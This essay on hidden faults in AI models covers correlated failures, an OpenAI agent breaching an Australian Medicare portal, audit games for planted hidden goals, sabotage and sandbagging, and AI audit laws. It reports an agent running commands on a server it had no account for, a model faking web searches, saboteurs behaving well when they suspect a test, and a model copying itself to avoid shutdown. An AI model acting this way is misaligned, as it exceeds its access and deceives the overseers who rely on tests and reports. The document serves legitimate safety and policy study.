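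They also showed that a single answer is a weak guide to how a model will respond over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when limited to its most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts per request, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low figure for one test question is therefore poor evidence of how the model will answer when a user words the question differently.

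*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how often a model shows rare behaviour and needs no access to its weights. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the ones that lead to the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they keep a tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour that one prompt in 1,000 would cause. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. But the prompts are generated by a mathematical rule rather than written by people, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

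OpenAI has real user prompts, and in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used them to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those observed after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version, but they were better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

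The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix. The limit set by sample size is harder to overcome, and they acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

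### One fault in every copy

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a product built on an AI model, and each faulty product causes a $1 million loss. If each product has an independent 10 per cent chance of being faulty, about 100 will be, and the total loss will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million. If instead they all use the same model, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the total loss will be either nothing or $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases.

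A developer with assets of $200 million could pay for the losses from the independent faults but only a fifth of the losses from the shared one. By Shavell's reasoning about limited assets, the developer has too little reason to prevent the shared fault.

The two situations also call for different inspections. If the faults are independent, inspectors who thoroughly examine 29 products have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. If the products share a fault, examining 29 is no better than examining one. Checking a model could therefore be much cheaper than inspecting aircraft, because inspectors don't have to open every unit. But if they miss the fault, they miss it in every product.

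The losses may also arrive on the same day, depending on what triggers the fault. If rare, unrelated prompts trigger it, failures will be scattered over weeks, and the developer may have time to react. If many copies encounter the same trigger at once, such as a date or a change to a website that many agents use, thousands could fail within minutes.

### Do different models fail together?

Companies could protect themselves by using models from several developers, but only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard,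 with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because people as well as models tend to pick a plausible wrong answer. Also, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong on the same question.

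*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to that. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because all forecasters face the same surprising outcomes.

These figures make it a poor default to assume that models fail independently. If two models each fail on 1 per cent of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail on about one task in 200, compared with one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The figures can't be used directly to estimate shared safety faults, because neither study measured dangerous behaviour.

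Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgements could affect hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20 per cent of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Some of them may have deserved rejection, since all the firms had the same job description, but applying to more firms helped applicants much less than it would have with independent rankings.

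### How long did one breach go unnoticed?

The OpenAI agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's later email to the government, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account. It then read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

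The dates in the table are in Australian time. Most come from Information Age, but the announcement date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
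| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, a difference probably due to time zones.

In this case the failure itself stayed hidden, so it did not end the fault's exposure time, whereas the earlier examples assumed that a failure would. OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the Australian government now has to find out why its own systems missed it. If the one-in-10-million fault had gone unnoticed for 54 days at a billion uses a day, it would have caused about 5,400 failures.

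The discovery delay doesn't give the full exposure time of the agent's fault, because nobody has established when the agent first became prone to bypassing restrictions. The exposure time of the portal's own hidden fault is easier to bound. Services Australia began to confirm the vulnerability on 14 September, so the portal probably remained vulnerable for at least 87 days after the breach. OpenAI could have shortened that period by about four weeks by sending the email as soon as it had documented the breach.

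Dividing one breach by billions of runs would not give a useful failure rate, because most of those runs probably never involved a website refusing a request. OpenAI said its review found activity involving several Australian government websites, so the count of one may be too low.

### How many incidents raise no alarm?

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classifies 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents (53 per cent) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

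That percentage is not a reliable estimate for AI failures in general. The incidents come from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and the press, so most are severe. Bajaj alone decided which ones were silent. A second engineer checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure. One of the 36 is the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved conventional accounting software. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system, a type that Bajaj defines as silent. Without those five, the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45 per cent.

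The direction of the remaining bias is unclear. The collection leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, which makes silent failures look rarer than they are. It also leaves out many minor crashes that set off an alarm but that newspapers never reported, which makes silent failures look more common than they are.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) uses a larger collection of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5 per cent). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the rest. Companies rarely publicise problems that they catch and fix themselves, so the share that internal monitoring catches is probably higher. Still, these figures suggest that a public record of AI failures depends heavily on outsiders noticing them.

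An AI model's failures can be hard to notice because they can look like normal answers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of a personal assistant that Wu built and operated, describes 22 failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error message got into the text that the model was summarising, and the model wrote a convincing report about a fictitious crisis at a technology company. A person reading the output caught about 70 per cent of the failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests caught almost none. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study can't show how common they are.

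### How AI models differ from aircraft

An aircraft design may fly for decades with few changes, so evidence about it accumulates. Williams and colleagues analysed four successive ChatGPT models released within about eight months. Calculator hacking first appeared in the second, GPT-5.1, so a clean record for the original GPT-5 would not have shown that its successor was free of the fault. A single version can also change while in service. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and other settings.

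Developers who run a model on their own servers can switch it off or restore an earlier version within hours, whereas airlines needed about three days to change the software on most of the affected A320s. But speed helps only after someone has discovered the fault. In the Australian case, the breach had gone unnoticed for weeks, so switching off the agent a few hours sooner or later would have mattered little.

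Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. They can release a corrected version, but they can't recall the copies people already have or make anyone install the new one. The exposure time of a fault in published weights therefore has no fixed end.

Regulators also have no register of where AI models are running, whereas the FAA could count the registered aircraft that its rule on fatigue damage covered. The provider of a hosted model can count queries and paying customers but may not know what each customer has built. When a model's weights are published, the number of downloads is a poor guide to its use, because people can copy the files and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a million users. A regulator who learned of a dangerous fault in such a model would be no better able to find the copies in use than NHTSA was to find the illegally imported inflators.

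## How well can present checks find hidden faults in AI models?

The value of a check on an AI model depends mainly on its coverage. AI researchers have begun to measure coverage by planting known faults in models and counting how many a check finds.

### A hidden goal for auditors to find

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has goals or behaviours its developer did not intend. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue such a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the goal was. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means chasing high scores in training instead of doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training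 data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

With only four teams, this result is consistent with any true success rate between 19 and 99 per cent. The teams also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes an AI agent that plays the same game many times from the same starting point. Working alone, the agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When a second program pooled the findings of many parallel attempts, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

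Four independent attempts would have had a 43 per cent chance of at least one success, so the gain from pooling many attempts was modest. This was partly because the program also had to pick the right answer from the findings. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and attempts that begin with the same wrong idea will miss the same fault. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

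### Tests with fixed questions

A behavioural test set uses prompts and a rule for scoring the answers to measure how often a model fails on those prompts. It works best for faults that have already been described. Anthropic built a second agent that receives a description of a fault and writes a test for it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the fault from those without it. Most of the unsuccessful tests were for a few subtle or rare behaviours.

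A fixed test can easily miss a fault that its designers did not anticipate. The company Perplexity retrained a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to remove political censorship, and a fixed test indicated that this had worked. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss, using each refused topic to look for related ones. The program found many politically sensitive topics that a compressed version of Perplexity's model still refused to discuss.

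Rager and colleagues tested this search on Tulu 3, whose published training data include 36 kinds of request that the model should refuse. The search found 30 of them according to their breakdown by category, although their summary gives 31. Asking the model directly for a list found 28. Both methods found every category of harmful request, such as malicious uses and misinformation. The misses were mostly requests that treat the model as a person, for example by asking it to share a dream.

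A model can score zero because the test never gave it occasion to show the fault. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a model could react to an imminent shutdown by copying itself elsewhere. Several models scored zero because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Such runs shouldn't count as successful trials.

### Open-ended audits

In an open-ended audit, the auditor starts without a list of faults, puts the model in many situations and reports what seems wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well an AI agent does this. They made 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to those behaviours. Some flattered every user, for example, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of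 tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and an auditor doesn't know which group a real model resembles.

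The averages also combine very different results for different faults. Using conversation alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. It identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that stages long conversations with a model, it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 investigations and the excessive agreement in 41. An auditor would therefore probably find more by using both methods than by repeating either one.

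These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model had a planted fault, and the agent received no penalty for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A developer who received ten suspected faults for every model would have to investigate them all.

Anthropic audits new Claude models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of that audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two that were not saboteurs. The auditing tool Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five correctly.

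Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations usually flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A regulator who required an automated audit and accepted its summary score would have missed two of the saboteurs, although neither was trying to hide.

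Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but it shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the check would catch at least 37 per cent of saboteurs of this kind. The check also cleared both sound models, but at the same confidence level its false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 per cent.

### When sound models look faulty

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a harder game that directly tested for false alarms. Auditors looked for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, for example to look harmless in a test of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and gave some of them harmless but odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity.

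They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers. They recommended the other sandbagger as the only model fit to deploy, and they were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three sound models was sandbagging.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one sound model, but became less suspicious of the sandbagger they had caught. Their final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues say that the game is too small to estimate detection rates, and the opposing team was trying to defeat the auditors. But in both rounds, the auditors flagged a larger share of the sound models than of the sandbaggers. Under the break-even rule, a check that does this consistently is not worth doing even if it is free.

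One training technique corrected sandbagging much better than it detected it. When Taylor and colleagues trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, both regained their full performance on that test. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement does not prove sandbagging. But a developer could apply the training to every model before measuring its abilities, without finding out which ones need it, much as NHTSA wanted to replace every ARC inflator. Models that sandbag without having been made to may be harder to correct than these were.

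It can also be unclear whether an alarm is false. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one model was marked for tampering because it read a protected answer key. The model had already worked out the answers, and the key did not change what it submitted. Reading the key broke a rule, but whether that should delay the model's release depends on what the test is for.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's weights can examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces as it runs. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to recognise something such as deception. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, such as "criticism of government". These tools could reveal a fault that does not show in the model's answers.

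In the sandbagging game, probes pointed to deception in a model that the auditors had cleared after reading its answers. But some of the harmless habits also set off the probes, and the auditors did not trust the probe results enough to change their verdict.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the average success rate of five such tools with that of conversation alone. The tools raised the rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models and made little difference on another. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on the two groups with stronger training against confession. A tool can waste an agent's time by suggesting false leads. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have.

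Even accurate evidence may not help if the auditor fails to follow it up. One planted fault was a habit of writing code that passes a programmer's tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. In a different group of investigations, the same tool helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts instead of one. A measured success rate therefore depends on both the tool and the auditor using it, and a more capable auditor might get more from the same evidence.

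### Reviewing training data and the people who use it

A fault may leave a trace in the data that taught it to the model. Reviewers, or another AI model, can search these data for suspicious examples, and Anthropic found that such a search was one of the keys to solving the hidden-goal game. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that fixed sets of audit prompts never detected a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured, while a review of the training data identified planted examples.

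A review of training data can miss faults that come from the scoring rules used in training, because these faults can arise even when no single document looks suspicious. It also requires access that outsiders rarely have. Rager and colleagues note that the developers of Claude, GPT and several other models keep most of their training data on preferred behaviour secret.

Auditors can also examine the development process. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) worry that staff no longer understand the work AI agents do for them. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of a developer's research and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. A failed audit would block the release of anything that depends on that work until the staff can explain it.

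If a share r of the work would fail, the number of randomly chosen audits needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure is

n = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − r)

This is the rule of three with a stricter standard, so for small r the answer is about 4.6 ÷ r. The first three rows of the table come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the last row uses the same formula with a lower failure rate.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | For 90% | For 99% |
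|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would be affordable and would very probably reveal a widespread problem. Detecting a 1 per cent failure rate takes 459, so Bodkin and colleagues recommend also auditing work that shows signs of trouble. The table assumes that failures are independent and that an audit always detects poor understanding. If audits detected only half the cases, 919 would be needed instead of 459.

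The formula is harder to apply to models. A developer releases only a few models a year, so nobody can draw 459 at random. Auditors can instead sample situations in which one model might misbehave, but they can't easily tell whether the sample resembles real use. The sample may also miss a fault that appears in only one kind of situation. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a 30 per cent rate of one kind of misbehaviour came entirely from a single scenario. Without that scenario, the rate would have been zero, however often the auditor repeated the others.

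### Monitoring in use

Monitoring software reads a model's outputs and logs and raises an alert when something in them matches a rule. It cannot prevent the first failure, but it can shorten the exposure time. Wu reviewed 15 of the personal assistant's silent failures to see whether the system's audit, a daily set of automatic checks, could have prevented them.

The audit as it stood before each incident would have fully prevented none of the 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit had missed the cause because nobody had thought of that kind of problem, so more diligent use of the existing checks would not have helped. After Wu added new checks, the audit could at least partly block recurrences of 13 of the 15.

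This evidence comes from one system and was judged by the system's owner, and the checks covered the software around the models more than the models themselves. But the reason the checks missed faults applies to any fixed list of checks. A regulator who requires such a list should expect it to catch mainly repeats of known faults. Finding new ones would require open-ended audits, people who read the output, or both.

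Wu also found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking part of the system, when a new check did not detect the fault. Checks can therefore have hidden faults too, and planting a fault in the system is a good way to find them. Wu later added an AI model that reviewed the assistant's output every day, and it found real problems, including two in itself.

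### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Manufacturers test sterilisers with spores that are unusually hard to kill, so the test is harder than the real task. Researchers test checks on AI models with planted faults, but nobody knows whether these are harder or easier to find than natural ones.

The measured success rates could be too high or too low for natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of it in a way that tools can often read, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. If so, the measured rates are too high. But the sandbagging models had learned to underperform directly, without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about sandbagging could be easier to catch, because auditors might read its reasoning.

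Planting a fault can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published test models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models scored less than half as well as the original model on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, one tool for reading activations also recovered the hidden rule more accurately, so the damage had made that tool look worse than it was. They also found that one common way of planting faults leaves traces in the activations, which can reveal the fault and make a tool look better than it is.

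The researchers recommend checking that a test model has kept its general abilities and behaves naturally apart from the planted fault. They also built test models with more realistic faults, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. A medical model could plausibly pick up such a bias in ordinary training, so an audit's success in detecting it is more relevant to a regulator than success in detecting an artificial rule about cars.

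Natural faults are the better test of a check when someone can establish independently what the faults are, as with Tulu 3, whose training data is published, but this is usually impossible. Anthropic's auditing agents found several unexpected behaviours in Claude 4 models, but the share they found can't be calculated because nobody knows how many they missed. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can find certain faults planted deliberately by a developer or an intruder.

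### Does the model behave the same under test?

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so a tester can't assume that a fault will show up during the test. A mechanic inspecting a turbine disk with ultrasound can assume that any crack will stay open during the inspection. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models behaved differently when being evaluated.

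In the Anthropic experiment, Petri posed as an employee and demanded that one of the saboteurs release another model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn trust and allow more sabotage later. It then refused. A test that scored only the final action would have counted the refusal in the saboteur's favour. The reasoning revealed the motive only because the saboteur had not learned to hide its intentions.

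Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the scenarios it takes to be real and always behaves well when it recognises a test. An audit uses 700 separate scenarios, about as many as there were starting instructions in the Anthropic experiment.

| Share of scenarios that the model recognises as tests | Chance that the audit shows the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 90% | 50% |
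| 99% | 7% |

The table assumes that the model recognises each scenario independently. If all the scenarios share a feature that gives them away, the model may recognise every one, and extra scenarios would add nothing.

Developers can estimate how often a model recognises tests by counting the conversations in which its written reasoning mentions one. This count is probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The count also doesn't show whether recognising a test changed what the model did. A model that behaves well only when tested could have the same recognition rate and the same perfect test score as one that always behaves well.

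Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognise audits, which they list as future work, so their three successes give little assurance about a model that recognises when it is being audited. Realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replaying of past ChatGPT conversations, should help. Reviewing the training data avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

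### Coverage and false alarms by type of check

The figures below come from different models and different faults, so they do not rank the checks.

| Check | Measured coverage | Conditions | False alarms and other unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 88% of tests told faulty models from sound ones | An AI agent wrote each test from a description of the fault | Coverage of faults that nobody has described is unknown |
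| Search for refused topics | 30 of 36 | One small model with published training data | Coverage of faults other than refusals is unknown |
| Open-ended audit by an AI agent | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | Ten guesses per investigation; every model had a planted fault | False-alarm rate not measured |
| Open-ended audit by a person with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | The saboteurs did not try to hide | No false alarms on 2 sound models; coverage of models that hide or recognise tests is unknown |
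| Audit for sandbagging | 1 of 2 in each round | Another team tried to mislead the auditors | 3 of 3 sound models flagged, then 2 of 3 |
| Inspection of activations | Raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, lowered it on others | An AI agent used the tools alongside conversation | Harmless habits set off probes; rate in ordinary models is unknown |
| Review of training data | Identified planted examples; no general rate | Requires access to the data | Coverage of faults without suspicious examples is unknown |
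| Fixed automatic checks in use | 0 of 15 incidents fully prevented; 13 of 15 at least partly blocked afterwards | One personal assistant, judged by its owner | False-alarm rate and performance in other systems are unknown |

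## Which mandatory checks on AI does the argument support?

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws on the most capable AI models. All require developers to disclose some safety information, but only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The general argument for a mandatory check depends on evidence that a hidden fault could exist and on a check that can find it, so it supports some of these duties better than others.

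### What the laws require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to expose weaknesses, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

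The American laws cover AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's came first, in September 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

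The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats much of California's law and adds an audit. The auditor must be competent, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and has the right to see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as the most significant difference between the three state laws.

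| Law | What the developer must do | Independent audit | Time limit for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Not required | "Without undue delay" |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework | Not required | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish its safety protocols | Not required | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | Publish and follow its own framework | Every year | 72 hours |

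Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for New York's time limit. California and Illinois also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In September 2026 California passed two laws that will regulate AI auditors without requiring audits of frontier models. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. It states that no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. From 2029, the second will allow only registered auditors to check whether AI companies comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

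Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The industry wants one national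 standard, while privacy advocates want Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What reasons the laws give

These laws rest mainly on how severe the harm could be. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. California's legislature found that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and cited no death or injury in its findings that a frontier model had already caused. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable as well as actual harm. It also covers the spread of harm "at scale across the value chain", which is close to the premise that many units share a fault.

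California also gave a reason for making disclosure compulsory. Developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", according to the text in AGORA. This is the premise that too few companies would act without being required to. New York's aim is "to create more transparency", according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois law opens with definitions instead of findings.

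The California and Illinois laws address hidden faults only in their detailed provisions. Both require a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model will get round the developer's oversight when the developer uses it internally. Both also list four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It counts even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

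These laws mostly leave out evidence that the checks work. California's auditing laws come closest, because they deal with the competence of auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), AB 1405 was a response to uncertainty about how to assure the public that AI systems were safe. Registering auditors helps with that only if the auditors can find the faults.

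### How much evidence should come first?

The International AI Safety Report (January 2025), by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, so a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the amount of evidence depends partly on regulation. Developers control access to their models, training data and incident logs, so if lawmakers demand proof of danger before they require disclosure, the proof may never appear. They point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. They recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, such as registration, independent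 risk assessments and incident reports.

A lack of evidence can be a reason to require reporting, because a duty to report is much less burdensome than a ban and so needs less justification. This reasoning would be circular only if lawmakers kept the rule whatever the reports contained.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) also want policy to generate evidence, through testing before release, disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They put more weight on tying each policy to what the evidence supports. They also ask how much risk AI adds to what people can do with existing technology. That comparison works well for misuse, such as when a criminal asks AI for instructions that are also available in a library. It helps less with a model that secretly sabotages its users' work, because no earlier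 tool did that.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with failures whatever their cause, and they warn that restrictions could concentrate AI in a few companies. They see a model that deceives its developer as an engineering problem to solve during development and deployment. But they too support transparency, the reporting of AI failures and protection for whistleblowers, and Narayanan also co-wrote the Bommasani paper.

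Their warning about concentration matters for hidden faults because, with fewer developers, more products would share each fault. Resilience is a weaker answer if one fault causes failures in thousands of copies within minutes, since people can't learn from the first failure before the rest happen. Resilience also depends on someone noticing the failures, which is the problem Casper and colleagues want disclosure to solve.

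All of these positions are compatible with compulsory reporting. They differ more on whether to withhold a model before it has done harm. The conditions for a mandatory check suggest a compromise in which a regulator may delay a release because of a test result or a failure in a related model, but not merely because someone can imagine a disaster.

### Repeated checks at set intervals

An aircraft part can wear out after passing an inspection, but a model's weights do not, so repeating a test on the same version reveals little unless the first test missed the fault by chance. A new check is worth more when the developer releases a new version, gives the model new powers or changes its standing instructions, or when researchers invent a better test. At the pace of OpenAI's recent ChatGPT releases, four or five new models would appear between annual audits. California and Illinois sensibly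 require a new report, with a summary of the risk assessments, for every new or substantially modified frontier model.

An annual interval suits the company's procedures better. Staff may stop running a test, or the test may stop working, as with the personal assistant whose checks ran empty code for months. If an annual audit always detects such a lapse, the lapse lasts six months on average. The Illinois audit checks the developer's safety programme much as the caretaker's monthly run checks the standby pump.

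Companies can prepare for an audit they expect. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the wards cleaner during inspection periods. Reading logs from the whole year reduces this problem, because the developer would have had to appear compliant all year.

### One order for every copy

An airworthiness directive requires a finding that the fault is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. A regulator could often make the equivalent finding easily for AI models, because every copy of a version has the same weights. NHTSA had difficulty deciding which air bag inflators shared a fault, but an AI regulator would have little such difficulty if engineers had traced a failure to the weights. If the cause was in one customer's software, the order to check should cover only products built the same way.

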